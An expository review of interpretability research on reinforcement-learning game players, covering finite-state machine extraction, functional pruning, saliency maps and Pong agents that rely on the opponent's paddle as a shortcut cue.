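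Small controllers of this kind performed nearly as well as the recurrent policies on most of the single-model tasks. In a drone task with 520,000 environment states, the recurrent policy reached the goal with a probability of about 0.61 in simulation. The extracted controller had three memory states and reached the goal with a probability of 0.58, calculated exactly, compared with 0.40 for a leading conventional solver. These controllers choose actions based on both the memory state and the current observation, so they can need fewer states than a Moore machine, which needs at least one state for each action it uses.

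The losses were larger when one controller had to work across thousands of variants of a task. In one obstacle-avoidance problem, the gap between network and controller widened as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues removed the discrete layer from the second network, leaving its memory continuous, it matched the original policy, so the restriction to a few memory states had caused the gap. Their method learns only from the original policy's observations and actions, not its hidden state. It can show that a small memory is enough for the behaviour, but the states it finds need not correspond to anything in the original network.

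Other work has applied the idea beyond recurrent networks that play games. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) extends L\* from automata that accept or reject to Moore machines, and *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extracts automata whose inputs can be vectors of real numbers. *Program Machine Policy* (2023) describes an agent whose neural network chooses which short, readable program to run next. The paper uses the method of Koul and colleagues to turn those choices into a table, encoding only the observations because the current program already serves as a discrete state.

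In *Remember what you did?*, the finished robot controller has a discrete memory. It replaces each hidden state with the nearest vector in a learned list, and the layer that chooses actions receives no other information about the past. The controller uses this design because the robot generalised less well when that layer received the continuous hidden state directly.

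## A Pong player whose memory branched on the starting position of the ball

The three-state Pong machine left unexplained what the images behind each of its ten symbols have in common. Danesh and colleagues, including two of the three researchers who built that machine, argued at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021 that minimisation makes such questions harder to answer. They examined the large machine that exists before minimisation and looked for the few places where an observation changed what the player did next. In Pong, the memory branched once per round on a tiny difference in where the ball started, and the player did just as well without the branch.

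### What minimisation merges

Minimisation depends only on actions and transitions, not on what is happening in the game. Danesh and colleagues give an example from Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player collects rewards in a maze and avoids ghosts. Four images lead out of one state of the minimised machine. One comes from early in the game, when rewards are plentiful and some ghosts have yet to come out. Two come from the middle, and a ghost is close to the player in only one of them. The last comes from near the end, when few rewards remain. The four images have no common theme that would show what the state stands for.

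Blank cells in the transition table add to the problem. Suppose that states A, B and C all have the action up. On some symbol, A leads to a state with the action up and C to a state with the action down, but no recorded run contains that symbol in state B. B can then merge with A or with C, although A and C cannot merge with each other. The algorithm has to choose where to put B, and the network's recorded behavior does not determine the choice. *Exact Minimum Field Partition for One-Step Prediction* (2026) notes, for a related merging problem, that when data are incomplete, the absence of an observed conflict need not be transitive.

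Merging can also create branches that the original machine lacks. If state U1 has only received symbol *a*, which leads to D, and state U2 has only received symbol *b*, which leads to U, neither state branches. The merged state leads to D on *a* and to U on *b*, so it is a decision point, a state from which different observations lead to different next states. In one of the Boxing players that Danesh and colleagues converted, the original machine had 1,320 states and no decision points, while the minimised machine had 15 states, all of them decision points.

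### Simplifying the graph without merging states

Their alternative simplifies only how the machines are drawn, leaving the states separate and the actions unchanged. Most states have a single successor, so a sequence of them can be drawn as one long arrow, or as a loop if it returns to where it began. Where several observation symbols lead from one state to the same next state, a single arrow replaces the parallel ones, because the choice of symbol makes no difference there. Specially marked arrows also replace the start-up and termination phases of the game.

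The decision points are then easy to find. The Bowling machine had 630 states and 552 observation symbols but only five decision points. The Ms. Pac-Man machine had 34 decision points, and 19 remained after Danesh and colleagues excluded the start-up and termination phases.

At a decision point, two different observations put the memory into two different states. This is good evidence that the observation had an effect there, but it doesn't show which part of the image made the difference or whether the difference helped the player. The group developed a separate tool to answer each question.

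### Comparing two images at a branch

The first tool builds on integrated gradients, a method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed it to correct a fault in ordinary gradients, which they illustrate with the function

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x).$$

The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a saliency map based on it would assign no importance to $x$, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1.

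Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$. The value for input number $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The integral is therefore one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change. The baseline for an image network is usually an uninformative input, such as a black image, that the network scores near zero.

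Danesh and colleagues use a second game image as the baseline. Call the two images $o_1$ and $o_2$, and let $f$ be the value that a unit of the observation encoder has just before rounding to −1, 0 or 1. Their differential attention map gives pixel $i$ the value

$$S_i(o_1, o_2) = (o_{1,i} - o_{2,i})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(o_2 + \alpha(o_1 - o_2)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

To see what these values add up to, write $g(\alpha) = f(o_2 + \alpha(o_1 - o_2))$, so that $g(0) = f(o_2)$ and $g(1) = f(o_1)$. By the chain rule,

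$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (o_{1,i} - o_{2,i})\, \frac{\partial f\big(o_2 + \alpha(o_1 - o_2)\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$f(o_1) - f(o_2) = \sum_i S_i(o_1, o_2).$$

So each pixel's value is its share of the difference between the two responses. A pixel that is the same in both images gets zero because its first factor is zero.

The difference in $f$ that is divided among the pixels can be very small. If $f$ is 0.52 for one image and 0.48 for the other, the pixel values sum to only 0.04. But 0.52 rounds to 1 and 0.48 rounds to 0, so the two images receive different codes and the machine may branch. A branch therefore doesn't imply that the network represented the two situations very differently.

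The way the total is divided is somewhat arbitrary. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the shares add up correctly along any smooth path between the two inputs, but the shares themselves depend on the method. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes a family of methods that replace the straight line with other paths. For example, moving from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$ raises the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ by 1. The straight line gives all the credit to $x_1$, while changing one input at a time and averaging over the two possible orders gives each input half. For a pair of Pong images, the straight line also passes through blends in which the ball appears faintly in two places, which the game never displays. A map of this kind is therefore better for suggesting where to look than for ranking individual pixels.

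### Functional pruning

The second tool, which Danesh and colleagues call functional pruning, tests whether a branch is useful by removing it. It first runs the machine several times and counts how often each branch is taken. It then works through the decision points from the start state onwards. At each one, it blocks the least used branch and sends the machine down the most used branch instead. The altered machine then plays again. If the score stays within a set tolerance, the removal is permanent. Otherwise, the branch is restored. The procedure then tries the next branch, keeping all earlier removals in place.

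The test preserves the machine's score, but the pruned machine may behave differently from the original, since the two branches may contain different actions. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who has two equally good routes to a shop and picks one according to whether the temperature is an odd or an even number. An observer could prove that the thermometer affects the route, yet the driver would get to the shop just as well without it. Danesh and colleagues call a machine a pruned open-loop policy if it can lose all its decision points and keep its score.

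The search is greedy, so it never reconsiders a removal it has accepted. A decision point that survives might have been removable if the procedure had tried the branches in another order. This doubt does not apply to a machine with no decision points left, because its score directly shows how well it plays without them.

### The branch in Pong

The Pong player had a perfect score of 21. It won each point with what Danesh and colleagues call a "kill shot", played in nearly the same way each time. The reductions turned its large machine into a small graph with one decision point, state 197. The machine reached this state once for every point played, then entered one of three loops.

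An image that sent the machine to state 275 and one that sent it to state 352 were almost identical. The differential attention map was strongest around the ball and at the tips of the paddles. The ball's appearance and position differed slightly between the two images because the game starts the ball from a very slightly different position in even and odd rounds.

So the player's loop in effect depended on whether the round was even or odd. This explains the choice between only two of the three loops, so something else must have determined when the machine entered the third.

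Functional pruning then removed every branch except the one through state 275. The machine now played the same fixed pattern every round, whatever the screen showed, and still scored 21, because the same shot worked from both starting positions. Danesh and colleagues regard the branch as a by-product of training. This is plausible, because a network that happens to respond to an irrelevant detail, and learns to play well in either case, would earn no more reward if it stopped responding.

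The text describes one decision point, but the table of results lists two for the machine with larger middle layers in its autoencoders and none for the machine with smaller ones. The extra decision point might belong to the start-up or termination phase, which the reduced graph leaves out. If the branch appears with one size of middle layer and disappears with another, its presence depends partly on the conversion. The original player's hidden state may distinguish even from odd rounds in both cases, with the smaller code losing the difference, or the larger code may have turned a negligible difference into two separate symbols.

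### Seven games without a necessary branch

Danesh and colleagues found the same result in other games. They converted players of seven deterministic Atari games into machines: Bowling, Boxing, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. After functional pruning, none of the machines had any decision points, and none scored lower than before. According to the text, Boxing was the only game whose machine had no decision points before pruning, which does not quite fit the zero listed for the smaller Pong machine.

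In Ms. Pac-Man, the attention map at one decision point was strongest at a spot in the middle of the maze where Pac-Man appeared in only one of the two images. It was weaker at a spot where a ghost appeared in only one of them. The score rose by 20 points when pruning removed this branch and all the others, so the map is weak evidence that the player was choosing a route to avoid the ghost. Before pruning, the machine took most of its branches only once in an episode, and no transition more than four times. The group concludes that Pac-Man and the ghost served as arbitrary landmarks and that the player had learned little general strategy.

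The players in the main analysis had learned with A3C, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Koul and colleagues also used. To check that the finding did not depend on this algorithm, Danesh and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more recent one, R2D2, replacing its LSTM with a GRU. The Boxing player with 1,320 states, described earlier, is one of these R2D2 players. Pruning again removed every decision point in all seven games without changing the score. The table gives the number of decision points before pruning and in the minimised machine. In each cell, the first figure is for the smaller middle layers and the second for the larger.

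| Game (R2D2 players) | Original machine | Minimised machine |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 3 / 2 | 7 / 4 |
| Boxing | 0 / 0 | 15 / 15 |
| Breakout | 2 / 3 | 14 / 19 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 21 / 25 | 27 / 19 |
| Pong | 0 / 0 | 3 / 4 |
| Seaquest | 28 / 19 | 23 / 21 |
| Space Invaders | 63 / 42 | 28 / 9 |

The R2D2 players of Pong had no decision points even before pruning, so they reached a score of 21 without the branch between odd and even rounds. This fits the view that the branch was an accident of one player's training or conversion.

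### Tasks in which the observations matter

Danesh and colleagues also applied functional pruning to three control tasks with an element of chance, because a method that removed every branch from every machine would be little help in understanding any of them. In those tasks, decision points remained after pruning.

In CartPole, the player pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, and each episode starts from a random position. When each middle layer had four units, pruning reduced the machine's decision points from six to two without lowering its score. Its graph centres on two states, one that pushes left and one that pushes right, and the machine usually stays in one for several steps before switching to the other. In both states, the attention values were highest for the pole's velocity, followed by its angle.

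Plots of the recorded observations showed when the machine changes direction. In the left-pushing state, it keeps pushing left until the pole's velocity becomes positive, meaning the pole is tipping to the right. It then switches to pushing right to get the cart back under the pole. In the right-pushing state, the decision depends on both velocity and angle. Because the two states use different tests for changing direction, the machine also appears to make some use of its memory, if only to keep track of which way it is pushing.

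The machine for Acrobot also kept two decision points. The player has to swing up two linked rods that hang from a pivot, using a motor at the joint between them. One state applies torque in one direction until the lower rod can rise no further, which the machine detects from the sign of the joint's velocity. The machine then switches to the other state, which applies the opposite torque and so adds to the pull of gravity on the way down. Alternating between the two states builds up enough momentum to reach the goal. The minimised machine for the same task had a transition from every state to every other, and the group could not describe it clearly.

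In Lunar Lander, the player fires three engines to land a craft. Its machine kept 184 decision points with one pair of middle layers and 230 with the other. The distance to the ground was usually the most important input, but at the first decision point the horizontal and vertical velocities mattered instead and determined which engine fired. Pruning slightly lowered the scores in Acrobot and Lunar Lander, within the tolerance. The Lunar Lander machine has too many decision points for anyone to summarise it as a strategy, although the attention values still help explain individual points.

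### Why Pong seems to need neither memory nor observations

Koul and colleagues had concluded from their minimised Pong machine that the player needed no memory. The later analysis found that Pong could be played from memory with no observations. The two conclusions are hard to reconcile if both describe what the network uses. A small example shows how the same recording can lead to both.

Imagine a deterministic game that lasts six steps and in which the player always sees the same six images.

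| Step | Image | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $p_1$ | up |
| 2 | $p_2$ | up |
| 3 | $p_3$ | stay |
| 4 | $p_4$ | down |
| 5 | $p_5$ | stay |
| 6 | $p_6$ | up |

A rule that chooses each action from the image alone can reproduce this game, and so can a rule that uses only the step number, because each image identifies its step and each step identifies its image.

If we build a machine from the recording with a new state for each step, every state has one successor, because only one image ever appears there. The machine has no decision points, so it looks open-loop. Minimising it merges the three states with the action up into one, and the two with the action stay into another. These merges are possible because each image fills only one cell of the table and so can't cause a conflict. In the resulting three-state machine, $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_6$ always lead to up, $p_3$ and $p_5$ to stay, and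 $p_4$ to down, so the machine now looks reactive. The recording would be the same whether the network that produced it counted steps, recognised images or did a mixture of the two.

The Pong machines that Koul and colleagues extracted resemble this example. Before minimisation, they had nearly one observation symbol per state, as would be expected if most images occurred in only one state.

The example also shows that a machine without decision points can't establish whether a player ignores its observations. A Boxing player that watched its opponent closely and reacted to every move would also produce a single chain of states, because in a deterministic game the opponent makes the same moves each time. The single chain in the Boxing machine is therefore equally compatible with a player that depends on every image, although Danesh and colleagues take it as a sign that the player relies on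 memory rather than on observations.

To tell the two kinds of player apart, a researcher has to break the link between step and image. In the six-step game, freezing the screen for one step at the start would be enough. A player that counts steps would then make every move one step too early, while a player that reads the images would be unaffected. Functional pruning breaks the link in only one place, by forcing the Pong machine to play its usual loop from the other starting position. The loop still wins the point, so it tolerates a small shift of the ball. This result doesn't establish what the original network would have done if the ball had taken an unfamiliar path in the middle of a round.

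### Is the result a consequence of determinism?

One could argue that the Atari result was bound to happen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that a player can earn a high score in deterministic Atari games by memorising a good sequence of actions. The paper demonstrates this with an algorithm called the Brute. It stores the histories it has tried and follows the best one so far, occasionally trying a random action to look for a better history.

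In the deterministic version of Space Invaders, the Brute averaged 1,432 points, more than twice the 673 of DQN, a well-known deep reinforcement learning method. Machado and colleagues then introduced "sticky actions", which give the game a 0.25 probability at each step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute fell to 148 points, while DQN scored 687. In Asterix, the Brute went from 6,909 to 308 and DQN from 3,501 to 3,123. Readers could not have told from the deterministic scores alone that the Brute depended on exact repetition.

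Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic game has an open-loop solution and that search methods had already found good ones for some Atari games. But a network trained by reward will not necessarily learn such a solution, and most of theirs did not, as the decision points in their machines before pruning show. If a network branches on its observations, one might expect the branching to be useful. Earlier studies of attention in Atari players, including some of deterministic games, had also given the impression that observations were central to the players' decisions.

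The reply is sound about the branches. Even if some open-loop solution exists, forcing a machine down its most used branches might not produce one, and the score in Pong or Ms. Pac-Man could easily have dropped. The reply is weaker as a claim about the role of observations in general. Between decision points, the recordings vary too little to show whether the network was responding to the image, and pruning does not test this. The control tasks don't answer the question either, because they differ from the Atari games in their inputs and difficulty as well as in having an element of chance.

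Danesh and colleagues also made preliminary attempts to analyse players of Atari games that include chance, but the method did not work well. Each episode consisted mostly of discrete states that no other episode visited, so no small graph emerged. They suggest two explanations. The conversion into discrete codes, or the reductions that follow it, may not be good enough for these games. Alternatively, the machines may accurately describe networks that have stored many nearly open-loop sequences and, when something new appears on the screen, continue with whichever sequence matches it best.

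## Pong players that followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball

The Pong player whose memory branched on even and odd rounds lost no points when Danesh and colleagues removed the branch. But other Pong players placed their paddle largely according to the height of the opponent's paddle, which normally stays level with the ball, and their scores collapsed when the opponent became invisible. The opponent's paddle was a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not what the task is about.

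The players that failed this test had no recurrent memory. Six years earlier, researchers had used saliency maps to examine a recurrent Pong player and reached a different conclusion about what it responded to.

### Saliency maps made by blurring

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) trained recurrent players for several Atari games. Like the players of Koul and colleagues, each network received one 80-by-80-pixel frame at a time, but it used an LSTM with 256 units instead of a GRU. It produced a score for each action and an estimate of the future reward.

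Maps based on gradients had been the usual tool for such players, but they were hard to read. A gradient can describe a change to the pixels that corresponds to nothing in the game. Covering part of the frame with a grey square has another drawback, since the square adds edges of its own. Greydanus and colleagues instead blurred a small region and measured how much the network's output changed. For a frame $I_t$ and a point $(i, j)$, the altered frame is

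$$\Phi(I_t, i, j) = I_t \odot \big(1 - M(i,j)\big) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j).$$

Here $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and the mask $M(i,j)$ is a Gaussian centred on the chosen point with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The result is blurred around that point and sharp elsewhere. If the ball is in the blurred area, the network has less information about its position.

Let $u$ stand for the action scores before the network converts them into probabilities. The saliency of the point is

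$$S(t,i,j) = \tfrac12 \big\| u(I_1, \dots, I_{t-1}, I_t) - u(I_1, \dots, I_{t-1}, \Phi(I_t,i,j)) \big\|^2.$$

Repeating the measurement at every fifth pixel in each direction gives 256 values per frame, which form the map. A second map uses the estimate of future reward instead of $u$.

Greydanus and colleagues could use the maps to settle questions they could not answer by watching the game. In Space Invaders, for example, they could not tell whether their player picked out individual aliens or just fired at dense groups. The map for the actions highlighted a particular alien before the player shot at it.

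### A player that seemed to watch only its own paddle

The recurrent Pong player beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. From watching the player, Greydanus and colleagues thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top, but the saliency map did not support this. As the ball approached, the map was bright on the player's own paddle and almost nowhere else, not even on the ball. After the winning shot, it was bright only around the ball.

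They attribute this to the game's determinism, which lets the player win with a precise series of actions and little need to check the ball in each frame. They conclude that the player had overfitted to this one opponent. This agrees with the later finding that a Pong machine could win by repeating a fixed loop.

However, the formula alters only the newest frame, which is a serious limitation for a player with memory. Suppose a network estimates the ball's height, taking nine tenths of the estimate from earlier frames and one tenth from the current one. Blurring the ball in the current frame then changes the estimate only a tenth as much as it would in a network without memory. Because the formula squares the change in the output, the ball would appear a hundred times fainter on the map. The map might therefore show little besides the player's own paddle, even though the player depends entirely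 on the ball.

So the map is good evidence that the player did not need the ball in that frame, but weaker evidence that it ignored the ball altogether. Blurring the ball in all of the last twenty frames at once would help distinguish the two possibilities.

The ball is bright after the winning shot, when, as Greydanus and colleagues note, neither paddle can change the outcome. The estimate of future reward can reasonably depend on the ball at that moment, but the choice of action no longer matters. A bright region therefore doesn't necessarily contain something the player needs to win.

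### Planted hints

To check whether the maps could expose a shortcut, Greydanus and colleagues planted one by adding a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame. The brightest pixel indicated the action that an expert player was most likely to choose. They then trained new players to predict the expert's actions. A control group received random hint pixels, so it had to use the rest of the picture.

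After three million frames of training, all the players scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them. In all three games tested, the maps showed a bright patch on the hint pixels for players with useful hints but not for the control players.

Greydanus and colleagues also showed videos of two Breakout players to 31 students and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without saliency maps, 48.4% chose the player that used the hints and 35.5% correctly chose the control. With the maps, 25.8% chose the player that used the hints and 58.1% chose the control. The maps evidently helped, but every student saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the same players twice.

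Anyone who saw the hint pixels light up could recognise the problem, because the pixels lay outside the playing area and a sound strategy had no use for them. A shortcut that involves an ordinary object in the game is harder to recognise. Greydanus and colleagues found a possible example in Ms. Pac-Man, where some partly trained players responded to the corridors Pac-Man had already cleared instead of to Pac-Man or the ghosts, apparently using the corridors as a stand-in for Pac-Man's position.

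### Shrinking the memory by one percent

Blurring doesn't apply to an LSTM's memory, because neighbouring units have no spatial relation to each other. In a preliminary experiment, Greydanus and colleagues instead reduced every value in the memory cell by 1%, which slightly weakens the memory relative to the current frame, and measured the effect on the policy.

In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest immediately before the ball touched the paddle, while Space Invaders showed no clear pattern. The players may have relied most on memory just before contact, but Greydanus and colleagues point out that the policy might instead be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. An equally small change to the current features at each step would have provided a comparison.

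The test can also miss some kinds of memory. A unit that stores one bit by its sign, like the GRU unit described earlier, would move from 0.96 to about 0.95 and then drift back. Its sign would stay the same, so the test would show almost no effect even if every later action depended on that bit. A uniform reduction also doesn't show what the memory contains.

### A decision tree that compared the two paddles

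The evidence about the opponent's paddle came from players whose policies people could read. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divided the policy into three stages. The first stage lists the objects on the screen with their properties, including their current and previous positions. In the experiments, a program read this information from the game's memory. The second stage uses fixed formulas to compute quantities such as an object's speed or the distance between two objects. The third stage uses these quantities to choose an action.

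For the third stage, Delfosse and colleagues trained a small neural network with reinforcement learning and then converted it into a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of comparisons. In a skiing game, for instance, the tree's output was to go right because the signed horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

In Pong, the tree based its action on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues then found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. They recorded 100,000 frames of Pong with a player that acted at random and compared the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle in every tenth frame. The Pearson correlation was 99.6%, and the rank correlations were 99.5% (Spearman) and 96.4% (Kendall).

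They suggest that the player came to use the opponent's paddle because the ball flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle the more reliable cue. This explanation would make sense for a player that sees pixels, but it is less obviously relevant to the tree, which received positions from the game's memory.

The scores showed no sign of a problem. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, and the score is the player's points minus the opponent's. The appendix gives an average of 17.2 for the readable players and 16.4 for ordinary networks trained on pixels, compared with 14.6 for a human and −20.7 for random play.

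### Hiding the opponent

Delfosse and colleagues then tested the trained players in a modified game in which the opponent was invisible but still returned the ball. A player that followed the ball could have played as usual, but both the readable players and the pixel players fell to about the level of random play. Players trained with DQN, a different learning algorithm, suffered similar drops. In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) give the example of a pixel player that moved its paddle down and missed the ball once the opponent had disappeared.

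In a second variant, the opponent stayed visible but stopped moving after returning the ball, so its position no longer indicated the ball's height while the ball travelled towards the player.

The pixel players in these tests were feed-forward networks that saw the last four frames and carried no hidden state from one step to the next. They also could not rely on a memorised series of moves, because the game used sticky actions, the random repeats that had made the Brute fail. They had to respond to the screen, whereas the recurrent player of Greydanus and colleagues may have won largely by repeating the same moves.

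Delfosse and colleagues repaired the readable player by removing the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. It averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong, about the same as before, and also played well against the invisible opponent. The second result was almost certain, since hiding the opponent can't affect a player that never receives its position. The score in ordinary Pong is more informative because it shows that the ball and the player's own paddle are enough to win. The repaired player won with steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach.

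Changing the reward also worked. When Delfosse and colleagues gave a player an extra reward for keeping its paddle close to the ball's height, it learned to play without relying on the opponent. The extra reward also led beginners to their first points sooner, reducing the steps a random player needs to receive any reward in Pong from about 2,230 to about 820.

### Why training hardly favours the ball

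A short calculation shows how little a player gains by using the ball when the opponent's paddle follows it so closely. Let $b$ be the ball's height and $e$ the opponent's, each measured from its average in units of its standard deviation, and let $r$ be their correlation. The best linear estimate of $b$ from $e$ is $re$, and its mean squared error is

$$E\big[(b - re)^2\big] = 1 - 2r^2 + r^2 = 1 - r^2.$$

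If $r = 0.99$, then $1 - r^2 = 0.0199$, so the position of the opponent's paddle leaves about 2% of the variance in the ball's height unexplained. With the measured correlation of 0.996, it leaves 0.8%.

The error in estimating the ball's height from the opponent's paddle is small enough for the player to hit most balls. According to Delfosse and colleagues, the player's vertical position can vary over 156 pixels, and its paddle is 16 pixels tall. If the ball's height were spread evenly over that range, its standard deviation would be about 45 pixels. The estimate would then typically be off by about 6 pixels at a correlation of 0.99, or 4 pixels at 0.996, both less than half the paddle's height (8 pixels).

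The correlation also affects the order in which a player learns. Suppose that the player aims its paddle at $w_b b + w_e e$ and adjusts the two weights to reduce the squared distance from the ball. The error is

$$L = E\big[(b - w_b b - w_e e)^2\big] = \frac{1+r}{2}\,(1 - s)^2 + \frac{1-r}{2}\,(1 - d)^2,$$

where $s = w_b + w_e$ and $d = w_b - w_e$. With $r = 0.99$, the two coefficients are 0.995 and 0.005. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent therefore corrects the sum 199 times as fast as the difference. The player first arrives at weights of about one half each, which reduces the error from 1 to 0.005. Only this last half of a percent gives it a reason to move from an equal mixture to the ball alone.

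Real players learn from points won and lost, and their networks are not linear, so these figures only illustrate the difficulty. Delfosse and colleagues also measured the correlation in games where the player moved at random. A trained player wins by sending the ball where the opponent isn't, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle must be further apart at the end of the points it wins.

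The same correlation misled a method designed to find what causes events in a game. Dillies and colleagues recorded the Atari console's memory during play and searched for simple formulas that predict how each object moves. For the opponent's paddle, the search selected the ball's vertical speed. The opponent actually moves down when the ball is below it, but the paddle and the ball have the same speed most of the time, and the search selected the speed formula because it was simpler. Dillies and colleagues propose changing the ball's speed directly and checking whether the paddle's movement changes with it.

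### Simpler games and human players

A lower score in a modified game could just mean that the new game is harder, so Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, argue for testing players on simpler versions of the games they know. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 200 variations of Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so the variations work by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs. To keep the opponent still in Pong, the program checks whether the ball is moving towards the player and, if so, keeps resetting the opponent's height to its previous value.

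Blüml and colleagues tested six learning algorithms. DQN, C51, i-DQN and M-DQN learn to estimate the future reward of each action, while PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly. The players saw four frames at a time and had trained only on the original games. The table gives their average Pong scores over 30 games, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

| Player | Original Pong | Stationary opponent |
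|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| Humans | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

Five of the six algorithms went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA's results hardly changed, and its 95% confidence intervals for the two versions overlap. So a player trained only on ordinary Pong need not depend this heavily on the opponent's movement. It is unclear why IMPALA was less affected, though Blüml and colleagues suggest several features of its training. They also point to its more complex network, but their appendix says the PPO players used an IMPALA-style network to process images, and those players failed.

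Two other PPO players received images of the objects without the background. They scored 18 and 19 in the original game and 12 each against the stationary opponent. Their images still included the opponent, so they could also use the shortcut.

The human figures come from an online study of 15 games, with 128 participants in the final data. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes and then played a variation for another 15. In 13 of the 15 games, people scored higher on average in the variation. In Freeway, for example, people went from about 18 crossings to 36 when the cars stood still, while the C51 player went from 32 to none.

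The human results support the claim that the stationary opponent doesn't make Pong harder for people, but they don't show that people understood the game better than the networks did. People lost heavily in both versions, with overlapping confidence intervals of −18 to −10 for the original and −17 to −6 for the variation. Blüml and colleagues measure the change relative to how far a player was above random play at the start, so three extra points count as a gain of about 55% for the human participants, who began only about five points above random play. People also had more practice by the time they reached the variation, whereas the trained networks stayed fixed.

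A player's score can fall for reasons other than a misleading cue. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive baby kangaroo, but it can earn more points by punching monkeys near the bottom. The PPO player had learned to pursue those points instead, so removing the monkeys and other dangers reduced its score from 13,525 to zero.

Delfosse and colleagues compare the Pong case to CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, trained players still headed for the end. In both cases, two things that coincided during training no longer did so in the test.

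### Is the player only confused by an unfamiliar screen?

Making the opponent invisible gives the network a picture unlike those it was trained on. The player's score might fall because this disrupts its image processing, even if it normally follows the ball. The HackAtari results show that this is a serious possibility. When Blüml and colleagues coloured the paddle and ball red in Breakout, the PPO player's score fell from 391 to 4. In Boxing, recolouring the player's own character reduced the score from 99 to −1. Neither change affects how the game works.

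Keeping the opponent stationary answers much of this objection, because all three objects look normal and each is at a height where it often occurs in training. But the combination is still unusual. The opponent's height and the ball's are correlated at 0.996, so the two are rarely far apart, and the opponent rarely stays still for four frames. Any test that separates two cues this closely correlated has to use somewhat unusual situations.

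The direction of the errors would help more than the score. A confused player could miss on either side of the ball. A player that follows the opponent should move its paddle towards the height where the opponent has stopped. One could record the height of the player's paddle, $p$, when the ball arrives in each round and fit

$$p = \alpha b + \beta e + c.$$

A player that follows the ball would have $\alpha$ near 1 and $\beta$ near 0, and one that follows the opponent would have the reverse. In ordinary games, $b$ and $e$ are almost equal, so the fit could not distinguish the two kinds of player.

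This fit could also reveal whether a player mixes the two cues, which can't be determined from the scores. Suppose a player gives each cue a weight of one half, as in the calculation above. If the opponent stops 60 pixels from where the ball arrives, the player aims 30 pixels away from the ball and misses. It would lose badly even though it used the ball as much as the opponent. The fall in score is therefore good evidence that most of the pixel players depended on the opponent, but not that they ignored the ball. The evidence for largely ignoring the ball comes from the decision tree, whose comparisons can be read directly.

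### Why the saliency maps misled observers

Delfosse and colleagues also made saliency maps for players that took pixels as input and later failed when the opponent was invisible. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. An observer would naturally conclude that the player was following the ball and aiming it past the opponent, as a good player would.

But the maps could not show how the player used each object. The opponent's paddle lights up whether the player is aiming away from the opponent or using the opponent to estimate the ball's height, because both require the opponent's position. The player's own paddle also lights up, because its position determines how far the player has to move it. The hint pixels were easier to interpret because only a player using the shortcut needed to respond to them.

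The highlighting on the ball is harder to explain if the player ignores the ball. Delfosse and colleagues take their results as a reason to doubt that such maps reflect a network's reasoning. But a player that uses both the ball and the opponent's paddle would produce the same map, and the map would then be correct about all three highlighted regions. The mistake would be to assume that a player whose output depends on the ball can also return it when the opponent's position doesn't help.

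### How the test would run on a recurrent player

The tests by Delfosse and colleagues and by Blüml and colleagues used players that see a few recent frames. Greydanus and colleagues used a recurrent player but did not hide the opponent from it. Their maps are consistent with at least three explanations of how such a player wins, and modified games could distinguish between them. The table gives the result expected under each explanation, assuming that the unfamiliar picture in a modified game does not itself disrupt the network.

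| How the player wins | Opponent invisible | Opponent stationary | Game repeats actions at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a fixed series of moves | No change | May fall, if the opponent's later shots differ | Falls |
| Follows the opponent's paddle | Falls | Falls | Little change |
| Follows the ball | No change | Little change | Little change |

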